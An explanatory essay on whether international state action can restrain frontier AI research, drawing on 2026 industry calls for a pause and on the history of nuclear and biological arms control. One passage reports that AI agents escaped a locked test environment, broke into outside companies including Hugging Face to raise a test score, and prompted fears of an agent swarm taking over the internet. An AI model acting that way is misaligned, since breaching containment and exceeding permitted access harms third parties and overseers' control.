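# Can international state action meaningfully restrain frontier AI research?

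## What it means for states to restrain frontier AI research

Frontier AI research makes the most advanced general AI systems more capable, through larger training runs and better algorithms, data and chips. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, do most of it. Some openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence, a step beyond AGI, would far exceed the best humans in nearly every field. A state restrains this research when it slows, caps or stops it. Rival governments might agree on a limit, one government might impose a limit on another, or a government might act in secret.

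States have tried for eighty years to hold back dangerous technologies, especially nuclear and biological weapons, with mixed results. AI is an unusual case because private companies lead the field, and in 2026 several of them asked governments to restrain it.

Restraining research differs from regulating products. In the summer of 2026, US officials intervened in the release of several models. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the AI company Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that its rival OpenAI had to delay the full release of a third. Such measures control who may use a finished model, but by themselves they don't prevent a company from building the next one.

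### What the research needs

Compute is the processing power that companies use to train, test and run AI. It comes from specialised chips, and engineers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print their finest circuits, so a handful of governments can interrupt the supply. China is trying to end its dependence on these suppliers. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese plan to catch up in chip production over about ten years, while smuggled chips and borrowed American advances keep Chinese models within a year or two of American ones.

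Compute is also the easiest input for outsiders to observe. A data centre big enough for a frontier training run needs land, cooling equipment and an enormous power supply, all of which satellites can photograph. Satellite images don't show what the chips are computing, however. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark warn that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that their inputs are general-purpose.

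Algorithms are much harder to monitor. Researchers at companies and universities devise them, and they spread through papers, code and the people who know them. Better algorithms yield more capability from the same compute, which is called algorithmic progress, and the experiments needed to find them can be small. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a team of AI agents the open safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed roughly 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97 per cent, for about $18,000 of compute. Humans had chosen the problem and the scoring rule, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Still, satellites and customs checks would not detect an experiment of this size, and a cap on large training runs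 would not restrict it.

Training data comes from the public web, from firms that pay people to write and grade examples, and increasingly from AI systems. Anyone can copy it without leaving a trace that another government could find.

Skilled people are scarce, and a rival can follow some of their movements through hiring and publications. But AI is taking over part of their work. By May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI processing a day by mid-August. Fortune (2026) noted, however, that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in.

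If this continues to its end, AI systems will develop better AI systems with little human help, a process called recursive self-improvement. Favaro and Clark expect that the pace of progress would then depend on compute and on how fast the systems find efficiencies. Compute is the input a state can most easily see and withhold, so its greater importance would make the research easier to restrain. But the work would be done by programs, which leave no record of hiring or travel, and that would make it harder to monitor.

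### Agreement, denial and disruption

A state that wants to slow a rival's research, or everybody's, can seek an agreement under which rivals accept limits. It can deny inputs, for instance by banning the sale of advanced chips. Or it can use coercion and covert disruption, such as threats, cyberattacks, sabotage and, in the extreme case, air strikes on data centres.

Agreement requires the rival's consent and a way to verify its compliance. Denial doesn't require consent, but it works only where the state controls a supply the rival cannot replace. To use disruption, a state needs good intelligence about the target and must be ready to face retaliation.

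Slowing a country that is behind is also different from slowing the frontier, though this is easily missed in debates about China. The leader sets the pace of the frontier, so if the United States withholds chips from China, it may slow Chinese research considerably without slowing frontier research at all. The United States gains a longer lead, which American companies could use to proceed more cautiously or could simply keep.

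States can also combine these methods. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore use the threat of throttling to secure a mutual deal. Denial would then be a bargaining tool, and it would be useful largely because the United States could give it up.

### What the companies asked for in 2026

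Calls to slow AI date back to at least 2023, when Elon Musk, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others signed an open letter for a six-month pause, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Three years later, AI companies took up the subject themselves.

OpenAI began with a domestic proposal on 3 June 2026. *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* proposes a US federal framework modelled on state safety laws, with a stronger role for CAISI, the government's AI safety and standards centre. The company said that no single laboratory or interest group should decide the pace of AI development and that democratic governments must set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*.

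Anthropic's request of 4 June was international. Favaro and Clark wrote that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". They promised research into the systems that a credible pause would require, and said that Anthropic expected to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Such a pause would require well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check the others. It would also require prior agreement on what starts the pause, what ends it and who judges disputes.

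Four days later, OpenAI made its own international proposal. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief executive and chief scientist, called for an organisation through which the world could "take coordinated action, including slowing frontier development when needed". It also put an automated AI researcher first among OpenAI's goals. On 10 June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked that government have the power to block dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

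On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broken into outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back an international effort to build the technical and institutional tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

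The blogger thezvi reproduced the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, with an early count of signatures: 546 from Anthropic (about a tenth of its staff), 350 from OpenAI, and 199 from Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. Amodei and Pachocki signed, and both their companies endorsed the statement. By early August the published total was 1,324, according to Willison (2026).

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* frames the companies' difficulty in slowing down on their own as a prisoner's dilemma: each would rather they all hold back than all race, but does better by racing whatever the others do. Anthropic's conditional promise, taken at face value, instead implies what game theorists call an assurance game. In that game, a company prefers joint restraint even to winning alone, so it needs only confidence that the others will hold back too.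 Better verification can solve an assurance game. It is not enough in a prisoner's dilemma, because a company that knows the others have stopped still gains by racing, so someone must also be able to punish it. Nobody has shown which game the companies are in, let alone the governments.

By September the requests had become more urgent. Pachocki called for "extreme caution" in an essay early that month, and OpenAI pledged to advocate compatible international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". On 12 September Amodei published the most detailed plan, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He had changed his mind because AI development had sped up sharply since the summer, as AI helped to build its own successors, and because the Hugging Face incident showed what a misaligned swarm of agents would attempt. He feared that such a swarm could take over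 the internet within 6 to 12 months.

Amodei asked for three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, which Anthropic committed to at once. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allows. Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised evaluators the same access. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, pointed out that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's policy chief, also asked for a national testing law and a block on sales of the most advanced chips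 to China, which meant that Anthropic was seeking an agreement with China and restrictions on its chip supply on the same day.

### Objections from the industry and its critics

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, opposed a coordinated slowdown. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that some technology leaders objected to the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. The July break-in counts against that position, since OpenAI had meant to confine those agents and failed. President Trump also resisted a slowdown.

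The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya objected more sharply that Amodei's plan would stop open-source AI and concentrate technological and economic power in Anthropic. The objection has some merit, because a large company can afford resident evaluators and long tests more easily than a small one, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. But Amodei may still be right about the risk even if his company would benefit from the plan. The objection is a stronger argument against letting the companies write the limits than against having limits.

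Others thought the requests too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, complained that the July statement was "softpedaling". He argued that if engineers disagreed about a bridge the way experts disagree about AI, the authorities would close it immediately.

### Amodei's ladder of agreements

Amodei ranked the agreements that rival states might sign by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest is a ban on a few narrow and plainly dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons or helping others make them. An agreement to test models before release for dangers such as cyberattack, possibly through a global standards body, is harder. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement is harder still.

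Only the speed limit applies directly to frontier research. A company could comply with a ban on AI-made pathogens and still double its training budget. Testing before release may delay a product, but it doesn't cover models that are only used internally. One of the two models in the Hugging Face break-in was, according to Nolan, an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

Amodei argued that a country would give up little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and that doing so may add a great deal of safety. He compared this speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side with its deterrent. The comparison helps explain why a state could accept a cap that binds its rival equally. It is weaker on verification, because states could count missile silos by satellite, whereas measuring how fast AI improves AI requires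 knowing what happens inside a company's computers. An equal speed limit would also keep countries in their current order in the race, which Salib expects China to refuse.

### How much delay is enough

Restraint is meaningful if it delays frontier research long enough to change what safety work or institutions can achieve. By this standard, the value of a delay depends on its timing. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. By September 2026 he believed "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to work on alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend.

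Amodei's later proposals can be roughly checked against the length of delay he thought useful. On 30 November Anthropic adopted a waiting period: for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, noted that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström found the 14 days absurdly short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the take-off of recursive self-improvement from the capability levels he fears. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to about a year to a year and a half, which just reaches the range Amodei thought useful. Both totals overstate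 the delay, because a company can continue its research with older models during each wait.

A delay is also different from a permanent ban. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants a legal limit on its speed. Proponents of a delay must explain what people will do with the time. A permanent ban requires showing that no amount of preparation would make the research acceptable, and designing controls that still work after decades of cheaper chips and better algorithms. Evidence that states could restrain research for two years is not evidence that they could do so for fifty.

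### Four questions for every case

Each historical case and each proposal raises the same four questions. The first is whether the measure slowed the research, or would slow it, and by how long. States can sign a treaty without any laboratory closing, and researchers whose building is destroyed in a raid can start again elsewhere.

Restraint also depends on whether anyone could observe compliance. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is sufficiently confident that the other is constrained too. Favaro and Clark distinguish detecting a violation from verifying that nobody has committed one, which is more demanding, and they consider even detection much harder for AI than for earlier technologies. They cite the treaty that eliminated intermediate-range nuclear missiles as proof that verification can work,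 but add that such regimes took decades to build.

A state that regards AI as a national interest also needs a reason to accept the measure. That reason may be fear of an accident, fear of losing the race, a trade concession, or the threat of something worse. These reasons can conflict. Amodei, for example, wants coordination with China but also insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

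Finally, states have to settle who is accountable for declaring that the danger justifies a slowdown, judging alleged violations and deciding when research may resume. Officials can do harm by keeping a limit too long or lifting it too early. Amodei's father died of a disease that medicine learned to cure a few years later, and a long delay to useful AI would put other families in the same position. If officials lift a limit too early, the people harmed may live in countries that had no part in the decision.

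## The Baruch Plan and nuclear inspections

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up if other states would accept international control of atomic energy. In 1944, before the bomb was finished, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating, because he foresaw an arms race. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study the proposals from this period for lessons about AI. They regard the episode as a rare case of influential people in a state with a technological monopoly seriously considering giving it up.

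### Ownership instead of inspection

In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission, and the US State Department needed a plan to present to it. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, recruited five consultants. David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency, led them, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was the best known. In March 1946 they produced what is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

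Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues began by trying to design an inspection system but decided that inspection alone could not work (*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, 1946). They reasoned that much of the process is the same for making power-station fuel and bomb explosive, so inspectors would have to judge a government's intentions. A single uranium separation plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments and keep track of where scientists worked. Inspectors would also need to know as much as the operators, because they could not look for a process they had never heard of, but few able scientists would want to spend a career auditing others. And as long as states ran such plants themselves, each would suspect its neighbours and so have a reason to start a secret programme.

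The consultants therefore proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own and run everything dangerous: the uranium mines, the refineries and the plants that made explosive material. States could keep research reactors and power stations under licence. The Authority would do its own research, including on weapons, so that it understood the technology at least as well as anyone trying to evade its controls.

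This arrangement would have made violations much easier to recognise. Only the Authority could lawfully run a separation plant, so any government caught running one would have broken the rules, whatever purpose it claimed. The Authority would also have spread its plants across several countries. If a government seized the plants on its soil, this would clearly warn the other countries, which would still have plants on theirs.

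The scheme depended on the fact that nobody could release atomic energy on a large scale without uranium. Barnard and colleagues admitted that control would be vastly harder if clay or iron could be used instead. They also relied on denaturing, which meant mixing another isotope into reactor fuel with the intention of making it useless for bombs. Other scientists called denaturing impractical soon after publication, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that history has not vindicated it.

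### Baruch's terms

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's report and changed it. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972) recounts that he left the mines in national or private hands, under the Authority's supervision, after mining interests had lobbied him. He also made punishment central to the plan.

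*The Baruch Plan* (Atomic Archive, 1946), the text of Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946, lists five offences, from possessing a bomb illegally to interfering with the Authority's work. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council can each veto its decisions, and Baruch demanded that none of them be able to veto the punishment of a violator. He argued that there would be little time to act, because a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

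The Authority would first survey the world's uranium and thorium and bring them under control, then take over the production plants, and deal with weapons last. The United States would also release its knowledge in stages, starting with enough theory to make negotiation possible, then most of the remaining science once the Authority existed, then industrial know-how, and finally the design of the bomb.

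The United States set no date for giving up its bombs, and in practice it would decide for itself when international control was good enough. Baruch promised that manufacture would stop, and that the United States would dispose of its existing bombs, once an "adequate system" of control was working and the punishments were in place. Acheson's committee had likewise written, in its letter introducing the report, that the report's plan did not commit the United States to stop making bombs at the outset or at any specific time.

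### The Soviet reply and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded on 19 June by proposing nearly the reverse order. States would first sign a convention banning atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, he wanted to consider enforcement measures only after the ban was in force. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay. In July he added that inspection was incompatible with national sovereignty.

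The Soviet position later softened a little. Cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November Stalin approved a proposal for special inspection bodies under the Security Council. According to Wu, in later talks the Soviet Union would accept periodic visits to declared plants but no resident inspectors, and its proposals barely addressed hidden plants.

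On 30 December 1946 the Commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to adopt a report based largely on the American plan, according to a New York Herald Tribune dispatch in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the Council sent it back for more work. The talks continued until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested a bomb.

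The negotiations did not slow the American or Soviet nuclear programmes. Zaidi and Dafoe report that the world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

### Why the plan failed

One explanation is that the order of steps favoured the country in the lead. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, wrote at the time that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The plan asked it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have withdrawn after the survey having given up very little.

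The Americans answered that they had sent most of their army home while the Soviet Union kept a large one, so giving up the bomb at once would have left the Soviet Union stronger. Any sequence of prohibition and control would have exposed one side or the other for a time. But the dispute over sequence can't fully explain the deadlock, because in 1948 the Soviet Union offered to let prohibition and control take effect together, and the two sides remained deadlocked over ownership and inspection.

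Soviet secrecy explains more, because American war planners knew so little about Soviet atomic sites that they struggled to choose targets, and a survey would have revealed them. Soviet fear of an attack was reasonable, since several American generals favoured attacking before the Soviet Union had a bomb, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening war. The United States also had a reason for secrecy, since full openness would have shown Stalin how weak its monopoly was. One war plan of January 1946 assumed a stock of 196 bombs when the country had about seven.

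Mistrust was severe. The American and Soviet governments were quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran, and Soviet spies had penetrated the American bomb project. Any control body would have worked under a United Nations in which America's allies had the majority, and a Soviet scientific adviser predicted that the body would in reality be American. Baruch's fight over the veto deepened the mistrust for little gain. If a great power had broken the treaty, the only serious sanction would have been war, and no veto could have stopped the others from declaring it.

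Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. Better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved it. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan, and Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up the programme. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and saw no urgent need to trade it away. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. Still, it is fairly strong evidence that a leader who expects to stay ahead and a follower who expects to catch up both have little reason to sign an agreement.

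### Coe and Vaynman's trade-off

The problem of secrecy extends beyond 1946. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals seldom agree to limit arms, when a deal could leave the balance of power where an arms race would have left it and save them the money. The usual explanation is fear of cheating. Coe and Vaynman find this insufficient, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting the other side inspect. They argue that with enough monitoring, a deal doesn't require trust.

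They argue that a visit to confirm that a base holds no forbidden weapons also shows inspectors how to attack it. A deal therefore has to be transparent enough for the monitoring state to catch cheating, and secure enough that the monitored state doesn't give its rival a military advantage. Sometimes no level of access meets both requirements.

They formalise this in a model in which one state might arm in secret and the other watches. Suppose first that there are no inspectors, only spies and satellites. In slightly simplified notation, the deal holds if

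δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects a round that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or war, G is what the cheating state gains from being armed, k is the cost of trying, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the largest reward the cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is its temptation to cheat.

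If the chance of success is 10 per cent and the cost is negligible, S must be at least as large as G when there is no chance of early detection. With an even chance of early detection, the minimum falls to less than a fifth of G. Inspectors raise τ, so if they did nothing else they would make many more deals possible. But they also worsen the monitored state's prospects in a war, which may tempt the other side to break the deal and attack.

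Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three settings that together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq had no forbidden weapons programme left to hide, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain feared inspectors would discover its military weaknesses, while France would not sign an agreement without inspections. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count. In the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

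Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block a treaty only because the trade-off prevents inspections strict enough to satisfy them. This is plausible for the Baruch Plan, but it doesn't make domestic politics irrelevant. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's later *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) finds that changes of leadership and social unrest can make agreements possible.

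### The treaty that came later

States eventually built a system of nuclear inspections by asking for much less than Baruch had. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate disarmament in good faith.

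IAEA inspections, called safeguards, work like a financial audit. A state declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors compare the declaration with the plant's records, weigh and sample the material, and leave seals and cameras behind. They mainly look for the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a first bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of the explosive isotope, uranium-235.

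An audit of declared material can't find undeclared material, as the 1946 consultants had feared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a treaty member, had run a large secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. The IAEA then drew up an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in the states that accept it. Inspectors still depend on the host government's cooperation, as Iran's long dispute with them shows.

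In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built their own weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining in 1991.

Kennedy was describing a danger he hoped to avert, so the gap between his figure and today's nine nuclear-armed states overstates what the treaty achieved. American pressure, for example on South Korea and Taiwan, and American promises to defend allies also helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. But safeguards gave governments that didn't want a bomb a way to reassure neighbours who might otherwise have built one. The trade-off was also milder for most of these governments, because inspecting a civilian power station reveals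 little about a country's army.

The treaty did not restrain the leading nuclear powers in the same way. The world's stock of warheads kept growing until it reached about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. A similar bargain on AI could keep most countries out of frontier research while the United States and China carried on.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that Boudreaux and colleagues applied to AI the lesson that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one nation's advantage. Nearly every state joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty even though it locked in an advantage, but both superpowers held that advantage, and many of the other states had no weapons programme to give up. An American AI proposal that left China permanently behind would be closer to the Baruch Plan than to the treaty.

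### Uranium and AI chips

Advanced chips seem to play a role in AI similar to that of uranium in nuclear weapons. Frontier research needs them in large numbers, few companies can make them, and inspectors could count them, as a draft treaty to halt superintelligence would require. Chips may be easier to control in one respect, because advanced chip factories have to be built deliberately, whereas prospectors found uranium after 1946 in places where nobody had expected it. Still, the history of uranium suggests that relying on scarcity is risky. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union would need a revolution in extraction techniques to use its poor ores, but the Soviets tested a bomb in 1949.

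The comparison is weaker on civilian use. Most power stations run on uranium with less than 5 per cent of the explosive isotope, while a weapon typically uses about 90 per cent, and an inspector can measure the difference in a sample. Chips don't differ by use in this way. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that uses the same chips to serve customers, do safety research and train stronger models. An inspector who has counted the chips knows how much computing the company could do, but not what it used them for.

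To find out, the inspector would need some information about the computations themselves, which might expose customers' data, military work or the company's best methods. This is Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, and it is probably harsher here than at a civilian reactor. Gan cites it but counts only the resources that monitoring uses, so his estimates of how long a pause could last leave out what a state might lose by being monitored.

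A count of chips also goes out of date. Physics sets a minimum amount of uranium or plutonium for a bomb, but as algorithms improve, a stock of chips that was once too small to be dangerous may become large enough within a few years. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a state can retaliate after any attack, while AI has no obvious level at which more stops being useful. That makes a cap on AI harder to accept than a cap on missiles.

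*Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) argues that atomic bombs are expensive and hard to hide, while weaponised AI is likely to be neither. This is more convincing for copies of a finished model than for frontier training, which still needs large, visible data centres. But such data centres also have civilian uses everywhere. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma that states want to limit a military technology without giving up its civilian uses.

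The same difficulty weakens the cleverest part of the Acheson-Lilienthal report. Under its plan, a secret uranium plant would have been a clear warning because no government would have had a lawful reason to run one. A large data centre is not a comparable warning. Some researchers have revived the report's idea of international control for AI, but an authority would get the same clear signal only if it owned or licensed every computing cluster large enough for frontier training. States would be handing over an industry that companies and governments use every day, whereas the nuclear industry barely existed in 1946.

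## The ban on biological weapons and the secret Soviet programme

Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment. Biological weapons involve no comparable material to track, because a laboratory can grow a large quantity of a microbe from a tiny sample and use the same microbe in a vaccine study or a bomb. In 1972 states agreed to ban these weapons anyway, but appointed no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed, then secretly ran the world's largest biological weapons programme for about twenty years. The ban is a close precedent for limits on AI algorithm research, which can also be small in scale, has many peaceful uses and is easy to hide.

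### A ban that depends on purpose

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited only the use of biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention also bans making and keeping them. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide by the UN disarmament office (UNODA). It now has 189 members.

Article I of the treaty bans any microbe or toxin whose type or quantity has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", in the text published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. It also bans equipment for delivering them as weapons. Lawyers call this test of purpose a general-purpose criterion. The treaty uses it instead of a list of forbidden microbes, which would have outlawed a good deal of medical research and gone out of date as soon as somebody engineered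 a microbe that wasn't on it.

The drawback is that outsiders have to judge intentions. A flask of anthrax is legal in a vaccine laboratory but illegal in a weapons programme. The American consultants of 1946 had rejected inspection of national atomic plants partly for this reason. The 1972 treaty did not create an inspection body and relied on members to police one another (Ward, 2004, *The BWC Protocol*). A government with suspicions could consult the accused state or ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

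The Soviet Union had long resisted foreign inspectors, and the United States had little incentive to insist on them. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in November 1969. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* recounts that he was under pressure at the time over the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. His government saw little military use for biological weapons, and it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

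### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union decided to expand its biological weapons programme before it signed the ban, between 1969 and 1971 according to Zilinskas (2016) in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. Russia still keeps the documents secret, so he relies largely on former staff, who were too junior to know how the leadership decided. He identifies the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov as the most influential advocate of expansion. Soviet biology was far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. He reportedly remarked that the party leadership would not pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas isn't sure the remark is genuine, but most of the former weapons scientists he and a colleague interviewed agreed that Ovchinnikov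 had persuaded the leadership.

A secret edict of 1971 ordered the creation of Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical organisation but reported to a military directorate.

Suspicion of the United States helped the programme's advocates. KGB officers told the scientists that the Americans were still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence knew otherwise, but military intelligence habitually exaggerated American threats, which helped generals obtain funds. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of a longer history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, describes a covert American campaign in the late 1960s that fed the suspicion by falsely hinting at a secret US programme. Some Soviet officials probably believed that the United States was cheating, and others found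 the belief useful. Inspections in the United States might have reassured the officials who believed it, but Ovchinnikov would still have wanted his laboratories whatever the inspectors found.

The best-known figures for the programme's size come from Kenneth Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, who defected in 1992. Alibek (1998), in *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*, told the US Congress that more than 60,000 people had worked on biological weapons, about 32,000 of them at Biopreparat's 40 sites. He said the military had stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons each of smallpox and plague. He also said the Soviet programme had been about five years behind the American one before Nixon ended American work, and then became the most sophisticated in the world. Defectors can have reasons to exaggerate, but a Biopreparat factory that an American team visited in Kazakhstan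 in 1995 had an estimated capacity of 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days.

The scientists also had peaceful explanations for much of what they did. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (Sahl, Pearson and colleagues, 2016) cites research in which these scientists made an anthrax vaccine strain resistant to several antibiotics. The stated aim was to let doctors give a live vaccine and antibiotics at the same time. That makes medical sense, but a weapons designer would also want antibiotic resistance.

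### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military site in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), because maintenance workers had not replaced a vent filter. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated the hospital records.

A Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt reported a germ accident that October. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes how American analysts then re-examined satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound, and learned that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city. The CIA asked the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson to review the evidence, and he doubted the agency's conclusion that spores had escaped into the air. As late as 1989 he told a Senate hearing that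 the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

Russia let Meselson's team into the city only in 1992. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reconstructed the outbreak from interviews, gravestones, autopsy notes and weather records. The team counted 66 deaths and 11 survivors. They began with 68 names that the government had used to compensate families, removed three people whose tissue samples did not support the diagnosis, and added one unidentified man. Soviet physicians had earlier admitted to 64 deaths, while early press reports put the toll at a thousand.

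The team then worked out where the patients had been during the day in the first week of April. Of the 66 patients they could place, 60 had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long that began at Compound 19. Livestock had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Five patients lived and worked elsewhere but had attended army reserve classes inside the strip, starting on 2 April. Between that morning and the first illnesses, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, so the team dated the release to that day.

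Meselson and colleagues could not determine how much anthrax had escaped. Their two estimates, a few milligrams and nearly a gram, differed by a factor of 150, depending on how many spores it takes to kill a person. American weapons specialists insisted that it must have been pounds. The amount mattered legally, because a gram could have come from defensive research, which the treaty allows. Fifteen years after the accident, outside scientists had proved where and when the spores escaped but not that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. A sample of the anthrax would not have proved a violation either. Sahl and colleagues later sequenced its DNA from the tissue of two victims and found an ordinary natural strain with no sign of genetic engineering.

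### Defectors and the Russian admission

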